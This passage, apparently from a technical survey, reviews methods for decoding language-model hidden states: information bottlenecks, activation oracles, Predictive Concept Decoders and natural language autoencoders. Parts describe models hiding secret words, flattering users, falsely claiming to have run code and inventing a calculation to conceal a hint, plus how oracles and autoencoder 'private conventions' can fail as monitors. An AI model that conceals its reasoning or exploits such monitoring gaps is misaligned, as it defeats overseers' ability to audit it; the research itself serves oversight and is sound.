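| What remains free | Access to all of H | Computation in the encoder and decoder |

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives every word an arbitrary tag, shows how description length differs from message length. To predict these tags, a probe must store something like a lookup table in its weights, and description length includes the bits needed to describe that table. An encoder can store the same table without lengthening its message. It looks up each word's tag and sends only the tag, which takes about as many bits as a real tag because the control tags follow the same frequencies. A short message is therefore no evidence that the subject model represented the property in an easily readable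 form.

Conversely, description length does not penalise a probe for having access to irrelevant information. In the two-bit example, a linear probe with a short description decodes A from a state that also contains B, but the short description does not show that A alone would have sufficed, whereas the bottleneck shows this directly. One could also penalise both the weights and the message, but this would add a second trade-off to set.

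The penalty on the weights matters less as the dataset grows, because it applies once to the whole dataset and so adds less per label. But the penalty on the message for each hidden state stays the same regardless of dataset size.

### Separating the words from the voice

Later work has put the bottleneck in several places. *VIB-Probe* (2026) detects hallucinations in models that combine images and text by compressing the outputs of their attention heads. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) trains a bottleneck on the last hidden layer of frozen networks to compare how much task information different learning rules produce and how efficiently. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the two bounds to search for a circuit, a part of a language model that preserves the information needed to predict the whole model's output. Behjati,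 Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Learning to Abstract with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, built the bottleneck into a transformer during training and examined the result with ordinary probes. Their bottleneck shapes the hidden states, so it is not a way to read an existing model.

The closest real counterpart to the two-bit example comes from speech. In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024) compressed the frozen states of several speech models in two stages. They first trained a text code from which a decoder transcribed the recording. Then they froze it and trained an acoustic code to predict either the speaker's emotion or identity. The second decoder received both codes, so the acoustic code did not need to repeat information already in the text code.

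Finally, they trained new probes on each code. These are the results for the base version of wav2vec2, in percent. Lower is better for word errors, and the last two columns are accuracies:

| Vector given to the probe | Word errors | Gender | Speaker identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Text code | 48 | 55 | 7 |
| Text code trained without the KL charge | 34 | 91 | 90 |
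| Acoustic code for emotion | 100 | 77 | 40 |
| Acoustic code for speaker identity | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Chance | 100 | 50 | 4 |

The text code supports transcription, but probes can hardly identify the speaker from it. The third row shows that the information penalty is responsible. Without the penalty, an encoder trained only to transcribe kept most of the information about the speaker's voice, even though the task didn't require it.

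The same row shows that compression did not improve transcription. The word error rate was 61% from the hidden state and 48% from the code, but removing the compression penalty lowered it further, to 34%. The code's advantage over the hidden state must therefore come from the encoder's extra layers, which the probe on the hidden state lacked.

The KL penalty bounds the information in the noisy code, but Mohebbi and colleagues gave their probes the mean μ(h), without the noise. The mean can retain small differences that the noise would have hidden, so the bound does not apply to it. The probes still scored near chance, which is good evidence that little information about the voice is easy to read from the mean, but doesn't guarantee that none remains. Gender accuracy on the text code was slightly above 50% in all eight models tested, and 55% or 56% in three of them. For a privacy application,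 one would want to try stronger probes.

### Discrete codes and planning

The target can also be the hidden states themselves. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used this approach to study how far ahead a language model computes. Their vector-quantised autoencoder replaces a set of hidden states with the nearest of K learned vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the states from that vector. The code is the vector's index. K limits how much information the code can carry (at most 8 bits when K is 256), so there is no β in the information-bottleneck sense.

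In one experiment, those 8 bits summarised all the states a model computed for a prompt in the layers before the last, about 135,000 numbers on average. A second compressor encoded the final-layer state behind each generated token in 6 bits. The experimenters counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information from the counts.

For sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code was most informative about the first generated token's state, and ten tokens later the figure had dropped to about a fifth. When models had to find a route through a small network of nodes, the prompt's code on short routes was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one might expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

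Each of these puzzles had two correct routes and a decoy that led elsewhere. When a model had given one correct route, the prompt's code held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45, or 1.82 for a model trained to predict several tokens at once.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that this avoids confusing what a network encodes with what a probe learns, because nobody trains a model to predict one code from the other. But the compressor is also a learned model. It keeps the information that most reduces the error in rebuilding the states, so it may drop a property that affects only a few entries. Low mutual information between two codes is therefore weak evidence that the states are unrelated. High mutual information is stronger evidence that they are related, because compression cannot create a relation, although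 counting pairs in a small sample can inflate the estimate.

A real relation between the prompt's code and a later state could exist without planning. Later states also draw on the prompt through attention, and the connections listed there determine each node's identity, so the two could share information even if the model worked out a node only on reaching it. The comparison with the decoy is stronger evidence because the prompt lists the decoy's connections too. It suggests that the model has already begun to distinguish routes that reach the goal from routes that don't.

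The experimenters rely only on comparisons within an experiment, because the absolute figures depend on the size of the list. As a check, they assigned hidden states to pairs of variables whose mutual information they knew. The codes ranked the pairs correctly for every list size tested.

### What the results depend on

The bound on the information kept can be very loose. Suppose an encoder sends A as a single number, with mean −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the code carries 1 bit. With a standard Gaussian for r, the KL formula gives a bound of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Most of the excess comes from using a single broad Gaussian to describe codes that form two narrow clusters.

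Learning r along with the encoder, as Li and Eisner did, tightens the bound. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) suggests that a later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, may have done better than the original partly because it isn't tied to a fixed Gaussian. Li and Eisner's figure of 50 nats per word is also an upper bound, so the codes may contain far less information.

The two bounds give a maximum for the information a code contains about H and a minimum for the information it contains about Y. Predicting Y doesn't necessarily require as much information about H as the encoder kept, since a better encoder might manage with less.

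The results can depend on the choice of β. When Mohebbi and colleagues held it at 0.1 or 0.3, the two speech codes overlapped. At 0.5 or more, training failed and transcription was no better than chance. They got their results by raising β gradually from 0.1 to 1, which let the encoder find useful features before the compression penalty became severe. A property missing from a code may therefore have been irrelevant to the target, too heavily penalized at that β, or lost in a failed training run. Li and Eisner's sweep over β is more informative than any single setting because it shows the order in which information disappears.

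The choice of target matters as much. The acoustic code for emotion identified the speaker 40% of the time, and the code for speaker identity did so 99% of the time. Both codes came from the same wav2vec2 hidden states, so neither figure measures how prominent speaker identity is in those states.

Codes can also differ between training runs. Swapping two tags' numbers, along with the matching parts of the decoder and r, leaves the loss unchanged, so tag 17 in one run may correspond to tag 40 in the next. In the two-bit example, sending 1 for singular gives the same loss as sending 1 for plural. If a third entry of H always equalled A and the subject model used only one of the two, the encoder could read either one with the same loss.

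Accuracy also varies more between runs when the decoder has a bottleneck. Over three runs of the emotion task, its standard deviation was up to 5.6 points with a bottleneck, compared with at most 1.3 points for decoders trained on the hidden states. Anyone who wants to interpret particular codes should therefore train the bottleneck several times. Mutual information is a suitable way to measure how well the codes from two runs agree, because renumbering the tags does not affect it.

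## Question-answering decoders with and without a sparse bottleneck

The bottleneck decoders built for parsing and speech each had one target, such as a sentence's grammatical tree or a speaker's identity. Predicting anything else from the same hidden states meant training a new encoder and decoder. A language model used as the decoder can take questions in plain English. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one to answer questions such as "What is the model's goal?" from another model's hidden states. Their decoder and its successors, called activation oracles, receive H almost unchanged. Predictive Concept Decoders add a bottleneck that passes the decoder only 16 active concepts per token, from a learned list of 32,768.

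### Hidden states in place of words

Pan and colleagues used a copy of the subject model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the decoder. They replaced the starting vectors of some of the decoder's tokens with hidden states from the subject model's layer 15, then added the question as ordinary text. The decoder could not read these hidden states reliably at first, because a layer-15 state looks different from a starting vector, so they trained a small set of added weights until it gave the expected answers.

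This training needs hidden states paired with questions whose answers are known, but nobody can work out the answers by inspecting the numbers in a hidden state. Pan and colleagues instead created situations in which they knew how the model would behave. For example, they might tell it to act like a pirate and then ask what colour the sky is. Another language model wrote questions and answers about this behaviour, such as how the model would speak. The resulting dataset had 16,732 examples.

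A decoder given the hidden states for the pirate instruction could read off its words. To discourage this, Pan and colleagues often gave the decoder only the states for the text after the instruction, which still contain some information about the instruction because of attention.

They then tested the decoder on six kinds of factual question. For instance, it received the hidden states for a phrase that mentioned LeBron James and was asked which sport he plays. The decoder was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, which inserts hidden states into a copy of the model without additional training. In another test, a hidden instruction told the subject model to pretend to be a certain scientist. Given only the states for the user's message, the decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the visible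 conversation.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a broader mixture of tasks. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each hidden state, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the subject model's hidden state *h* to the oracle's own vector *r* at each placeholder:

$$r_i' = r_i + \lVert r_i \rVert \,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert}$$

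The double bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales the hidden state to the length of the vector already there, so the oracle receives the hidden state's direction uncompressed but not its original length. Karvonen and colleagues added the hidden state to the oracle's vector because replacing that vector made the vectors grow excessively during training.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some came from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text whose hidden states it received. These examples can be made from any document without labels.

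The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about one word but never wrote it. An oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. Oracles could also describe how a fine-tuned model's hidden states differed from the original model's on the same prompt. An auditing agent that read these descriptions could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The agent did about as well with a specialised technique, but that technique needed tuning for each task.

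### Where a correct answer can come from

Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe could learn the task from its labelled examples. The concern is greater for an oracle, which was trained on a million examples and started with everything a language model learns in pretraining. It can answer correctly without reading anything the subject model computed. If the hidden states reveal that the text mentioned LeBron James, the oracle can supply "basketball" from its own knowledge. Recovering the nearby text and reasoning from it is called text inversion.

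Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could explain the earlier results. They repeated the six factual tasks with two models and added a baseline in which an ordinary copy of the model read the text itself and received no hidden states. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

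| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder, given hidden states | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes, given hidden states | 38 | 27 |
| Ordinary model, given the text | 64 | 68 |

The text alone was enough to match or beat the decoders. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's layer-15 states, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64%. The six tasks therefore cannot rule out that the LatentQA decoder used text inversion, though this result does not prove that it did.

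A stricter test uses facts that only the subject model has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned that model on biographies of invented people and asked about details such as a person's favourite food, using prompts that didn't state the answer. In one version, the details fitted stereotypes about the names. The LatentQA decoder gave the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given only the text. When they shuffled the details among the people, the decoder's accuracy fell to 8% or less on every question. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts, so it was using its own knowledge. With made-up foods, countries and sports, its accuracy was zero.

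The hidden states did contain some of these made-up facts. In a larger version of the test, a linear probe found the right answer 25% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The LatentQA decoder still scored zero, even after Li and colleagues trained it on the same kind of biographies. The comparison favoured the probe, which had about 2,600 labelled examples and only had to choose among up to ten answers, while the decoder had to write out an invented word. But it shows that the decoder's failure was not due to missing information.

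Activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test that Karvonen and colleagues built with shuffled details. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The secret-word results are also hard to attribute to text inversion, because the word was never in the text. Li and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to the earlier decoders, and the oracles can recover at least some information that the input text does not contain.

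The hidden-scientist test falls between these cases. The decoder received states only from text that did not contain the instruction, but the instruction appeared earlier in the conversation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different preceding texts almost always produce different hidden states. A decoder could therefore still recover an instruction's words from later states when the instruction's own states are withheld.

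### Vague answers and confident errors

Oracles have been less successful at finding out why a model behaves as it does. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that oracles performed at or near chance in three tests where text inversion could not help. When a model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. It could not reliably detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user when the model's written reasoning did not mention the user. It also could not identify what information was missing from a logic puzzle.

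The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the hidden states. On topics that Chinese models censor, the answers came largely from the oracles' own knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how an oracle can also fail to detect a particular concept after fine-tuning.

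Some of these failures may come from how the oracle answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles for Qwen models often answered "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test for answers that flatter the user, this kept accuracy at 50%, but the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits still separated the two classes well, with an AUROC of 0.83. An oracle's written answers can therefore score poorly even when its logits contain a useful signal.

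An oracle's wrong answers also look as assured as its right ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, used the secret-word game to look for a way to tell them apart. They compared several measures of confidence, including a number that the oracle wrote when asked how sure it was and the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. They also tried forced choice, in which the program scores each of the 20 possible words and picks the likeliest. In the last three columns, AUROC measures how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

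| Oracle | Accuracy, free text (%) | Accuracy, forced choice (%) | Stated confidence | Agreement of 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better guide, though measuring it takes 20 runs.

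Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and instead gave something generic, such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice produced the right word, so the oracle had extracted information that was missing from its free-text answer. But forced choice, like a probe, requires a list of possible answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list.

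### Training better oracles

Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to LatentQA's training questions. They argue that the hidden states often do not contain the answers, and that training then rewards guessing. To replace these questions, they had a language model split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the subject model's hidden states on that part.

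Bauer and colleagues tested the change on a new benchmark of 11 tasks, with scores adjusted so that chance counts as zero. The new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. They also fed states from five neighbouring layers to the oracle, used text that the subject model had written, and doubled the injection strength. Together the changes raised the score to 0.435. The improved oracle invented fewer details, and its score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal.

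In one of the benchmark's tasks, the oracle receives hidden states from identical words that followed different earlier text, and the task checks whether its answers differ. This rules out the simplest kind of text inversion, in which the oracle recovers only the words whose states it receives, but the oracle could still be recovering the earlier text. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on all the preceding text instead of the hidden states. It did about as well as the oracle, but they were too unsure of the experiment to treat it as strong evidence.

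Repeated sampling can also make an oracle's answers more reliable. One of Bauer and colleagues' oracles was right 46.6% of the time on the secret-word game. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Answers also improved when the oracle received hidden states from more positions. When asked why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last hidden state and 2.10 with the last 50. With the last 50, it beat an ordinary copy of the model that read the full text.

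For monitoring, reading the transcript can work better than decoding activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several ways to detect misbehaviour by Qwen3.6-27B, such as flattering the user or falsely claiming to have run code. An activation oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, while a more capable language model that read only the transcript reached 0.828. The best method, at 0.907, was to train the subject model itself to take on a separate role and answer questions about its behaviour. Two larger models trained on the same questions, but without access to the subject model's computation, scored 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that a model's internal states help with such questions, but that the oracle uses them poorly.

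### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

The answers of an activation oracle are hard to check because the oracle can use any part of a vector with thousands of entries. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, force the information through a short list that a person can inspect. Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. An answer takes five steps:

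1. Run the subject model on the text and take the hidden state *h* at each token from layer 15.
2. Multiply *h* by a learned matrix and add a learned offset, which gives a score for each of 32,768 concepts.
3. Keep the 16 highest scores and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining score by that concept's own learned vector of 4,096 entries, and add the results.
5. Insert the sum into the decoder in place of a word's starting vector, add the question as ordinary text, and let the decoder write the answer.

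In symbols, the code T and the vector *e* that the decoder receives are

$$T = \mathrm{TopK}_{16}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad e = W_{\text{emb}}\,T$$

TopK is the selection in step 3, and W_emb contains the concepts' learned vectors. Step 4 is called re-embedding. The decoder is another copy of the subject model with a small set of trainable weights, and it never receives *h* itself.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions and cannot just send the answer. It can also do little computation itself, because it only applies a single matrix and selects the largest scores.

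Huang and colleagues trained the system in two stages. In pretraining, they cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The subject model read the first 32, and the encoder compressed its hidden states for tokens 17 to 32. From those codes, the decoder had to predict the last 16 tokens, *s*₁ to *s*₁₆, one at a time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, T)$$

Here T stands for all 16 codes. Minimising this loss trained the encoder and decoder together, and the text itself supplied the right answers.

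In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. To revive them, Huang and colleagues added a second loss. For each hidden state, it selects the unused concepts whose directions fit that state best and moves them closer to it. This kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

The second stage froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions. The training set contained conversations in which the subject model had made an assumption about the user, such as their marital status. A separate automated system wrote a short description of each concept, based on the passages where that concept was most active.

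### How much the sparse code can hold

Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, it takes 15 bits to name one concept and 240 bits to name 16 in order. The order does not matter, which saves log₂(16!), or about 44 bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{16} \approx 240 - 44 = 196 \text{ bits per token}$$

The code also includes the strength of each active concept. If these are stored as 16-bit numbers, they take at most 256 bits, which brings the total to about 452 bits. The hidden state occupies 65,536 bits at the same precision, so the code is less than 1% of its size.

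But counted in bits, the bottleneck is wide enough to pass on the entire text. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it takes 17 bits to specify one. The concept names for a single token could therefore encode 11 tokens. In pretraining, the encoder produces 16 codes, whose concept names can hold about 3,100 bits. The 32 tokens that the subject model has read can be written out in full in 544 bits.

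These figures are upper limits, and the code probably carries much less information, because a linear encoder cannot assign arbitrary codes to hidden states, some concepts are rare, and others tend to occur together. Still, the code's capacity doesn't rule out text inversion. The top-16 rule does limit the number of concepts an auditor has to inspect.

The formal information bottleneck penalises every bit of information about the hidden state, whereas a Predictive Concept Decoder always has 16 places per token, which the encoder can fill without penalty. In the earlier example, the hidden state had two independent bits, A for the number of the subject and B for the source of the sentence. If a dictionary has one concept for each of the four combinations and only one concept may be active, the code is as sparse as it can be, yet the active concept reveals both A and B. With a suitable penalty,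 the formal method dropped B, which did not help to predict the verb form.

A property's presence in the sparse code therefore does not show that the decoder needs it for a particular answer. Its absence is also inconclusive, because when the code keeps only the 16 highest-scoring concepts, the relevant one may have ranked 17th. In some of Huang and colleagues' tests, keeping 32 concepts at test time improved the answers, even though the decoder was trained with 16.

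### Tests with and without the bottleneck

Huang and colleagues compared their system with a LatentQA decoder that had the same design and training text but received complete hidden states. They also tested their own decoder without the bottleneck, giving it the hidden states directly, although it had never trained on such input.

The first test covered users' gender and age, which were absent from the question training. After 18 million tokens of pretraining, the concept decoder was clearly worse than LatentQA, but from 36 million tokens on it did about as well. Removing the bottleneck improved results at 18 million tokens but worsened them later, once the encoder and decoder had adapted to each other.

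Another experiment replaced the encoder with one from a sparse autoencoder, which learns its concepts by rebuilding hidden states instead of predicting text. With these concepts frozen, the decoder performed poorly even though it had trained on them from the start. Concepts learned by rebuilding hidden states therefore don't necessarily work well for a decoder.

In the second test, Llama received a question about a large prime number along with a secret hint that contained the answer. When asked directly whether it had used a shortcut, it usually made up a clever calculation. The decoders often revealed the hint. The concept decoder did best without its bottleneck, with LatentQA a close second. When limited to 16 concepts, the concept decoder had little success until it had trained on 72 million tokens. However, the hint was in the user's message, and some of the decoders' answers repeated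 its wording ("top-secret shortcut"), which text inversion alone could produce.

The same problem affects the test for awareness of harmful requests. Huang and colleagues disguised 50 such requests in three ways, kept the attempts that got a harmful response, and then asked the decoders what the assistant was thinking about. For one disguise, the concept decoder mentioned the harmful act 50% of the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. For another, removing the concept decoder's bottleneck more than tripled its rate. Since the requests were in the prompt, a decoder could succeed by recovering their text. The test included only harmful requests, so the rates do not show how often the decoder would raise a false alarm.

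The test with injected concepts is better protected against text inversion, because the user's message was just "Hi." Huang and colleagues added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the message's hidden states. They made each vector by subtracting the hidden states for an unrelated paragraph from those for a paragraph about the concept. The concept decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did. After 72 million tokens of pretraining, it did as well with a 16-concept bottleneck as with none. This is good evidence that the code can pass on information that is not in the text. However, the vectors came from ordinary writing about each concept, so the test does not show that the decoder can recognise a conclusion the model reached by reasoning.

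Training with a bottleneck may help even when the bottleneck is later removed. In several tests, the concept decoder with its bottleneck removed beat LatentQA, although both had the same structure and were trained on the same text. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck had made the decoder sensitive to finer distinctions.

The sparse autoencoder's concepts were sometimes better for a human reader. Huang and colleagues listed the 16 concepts closest to each injected vector and had a language model compare their descriptions with the true subject. Both systems' lists usually included at least one related concept, but the autoencoder's included more that were directly relevant. The same autoencoder's concepts had worked badly as input for the decoder, so concepts that suit a human reader may not suit a decoder.

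### Tracing an answer to its concepts

Huang and colleagues describe the decoder's answers as auditable because everything it receives about the hidden states comes from a short list of concepts. An auditor who gets a surprising answer can look up which concepts were active. But the auditor sees only descriptions of the concepts, which may not accurately describe what the decoder gets from their learned vectors. In one example, a hidden instruction indicated that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were described as "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". These descriptions fit the answer only if the auditor guesses that both concepts stand for men in general.

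In Huang and colleagues' main example, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, and its responses usually explained the refusal as protecting the user. The decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues consider this independent support for the decoder's answers, since the decoder did not produce the descriptions.

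The support is weak. The full description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many ordinary sentences. It was active for nearly every request, but only about half of the answers mentioned liability, so it cannot explain why only some did. The question also suggested an answer about self-interest, and a language model can predict that an assistant refusing to help with a crime might worry about the law. It would be useful to compare how often the concept is active, and how often the decoder mentions liability, when the request is harmless.

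A second example has better support. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times or dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. On a calendar, 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected Llama's mistakes, which is evidence that the model uses date information.

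An auditor can test whether an answer depends on a concept by deleting the concept from the sparse code and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the decoder was relying on that concept, though Llama itself may not be.

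## Text as the bottleneck

People can read a Predictive Concept Decoder's concepts only through separately written descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), Anthropic's system for translating hidden states into English, needs no such descriptions because its bottleneck code T is already text. Training an NLA also doesn't require questions with known answers, because the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original hidden state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented NLAs for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). They also released NLAs for open models.

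### From a hidden state to text and back

The encoder, or activation verbalizer, is a copy of the subject model. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the hidden state inserted in place of one token's embedding, as in LatentQA. It then writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The decoder, or activation reconstructor, is another copy of the subject model with the later layers removed. It reads the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and offset turn its state at the last token into an estimate of the original hidden state.

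If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared distance between the hidden state and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(t)\rVert^2\big]$$

The program first scales every hidden state to length one, so the explanation does not have to convey its length.

The verbalizer and reconstructor train poorly if they start as plain copies of the subject model, because the verbalizer cannot yet read the inserted state and writes nonsense, as an untrained LatentQA decoder does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 the beginnings of many texts and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write each list from the hidden state at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to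 produce that hidden state from the list. Claude saw only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the hidden states contain.

Reinforcement learning follows. For the open models, each training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of hidden states from the frozen subject model.
2. Let the verbalizer write several explanations of each one.
3. Let the reconstructor estimate the hidden state from each explanation, and give a higher reward for a smaller error.
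4. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with higher rewards become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to lower its error on the same explanations.

A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's text close to what it produced after the warm start. This penalty discourages changes in the text, whereas the KL term in the variational information bottleneck penalizes information about the hidden state. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

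### The reconstruction score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average hidden state:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

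The reward favours explanations that convey whatever accounts for most of the variation in the hidden states, even if they leave out other properties. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the text conveys 70% of the properties in the hidden state. In the earlier example of a state with 99 copies of A and one of B, an explanation that never mentions B can still have an FVE of 0.99.

### How much 500 tokens can hold

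An explanation has fewer than 500 tokens. With a vocabulary as large as Llama 3.1's, the limit for the whole text is

$$500 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 8{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

A 500-token explanation can hold at most about 8,500 bits. That is 13% of the 65,536 bits in one of Llama's stored hidden states, but about 19 times the 452 bits that a Predictive Concept Decoder can pass on per token. Readable English uses only a tiny share of the possible token sequences, so readable text holds far less than the maximum. If each token carried 3 bits on average, given the ones before it, the explanation would hold 1,500 bits.

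The explanation in a text bottleneck could also contain a direct copy of the input, which is the simplest form of text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the explanation cannot reproduce the whole input, because they trained on passages longer than 500 tokens. They found some sentences copied word for word, but this copying did not dominate. Their argument does not rule out copying the most recent part of the input, which may matter most to the hidden state.

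### Hidden codes

The loss depends only on how well the reconstructor recovers the hidden state. A verbalizer could therefore write "plural" for every singular subject and "singular" for every plural one, just as a one-bit code can use 1 for either. The reconstructor could learn the reversed labels and do equally well, even though every statement would be false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private conventions by rewriting the explanations and measuring the change in FVE. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their passages each lowered FVE slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Removing contradictions from the explanations or shortening them to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but both changes also removed information.

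Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found similar results on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A typical paraphrase of an explanation by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of an unrelated conversation did. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15% as far. About one paraphrase in 20 damaged the reconstruction much more than usual, for no reason a reader could see.

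These results are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a consistent false claim, because a paraphrase keeps the claim. In the reversed example, a French translation would still describe singular subjects as plural, and a reconstructor that could process French would still apply the reversed convention.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested for such conventions in small artificial settings, where each text came from a template and the correct description was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. When Dingeto scored the explanations with a second reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output, the share of these false statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.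 A separately trained reconstructor can therefore expose a convention that a paraphrase preserves. The results show that such conventions can arise, but the settings were far simpler than ordinary text and don't establish how common the conventions are in the Claude NLAs.

### True claims and false claims

NLA explanations contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors are usually on topic. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% about a named entity and 24% about a specific detail. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes.

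They also deleted single claims from explanations and measured the increase in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy for individual texts. Among false claims, deleting those related to the topic increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this ordering is expected if the score depends on closeness to the right region of activation space, since true claims tend to be the closest.

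Denamganaï's main experiment supports this interpretation. It scored each explanation by how close its reconstruction came to the true hidden state. The original explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so this result is compatible with guessing. The reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true state, and changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees on average.

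Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims by the same released NLA and found a clear effect on reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. A related control detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject of the text.

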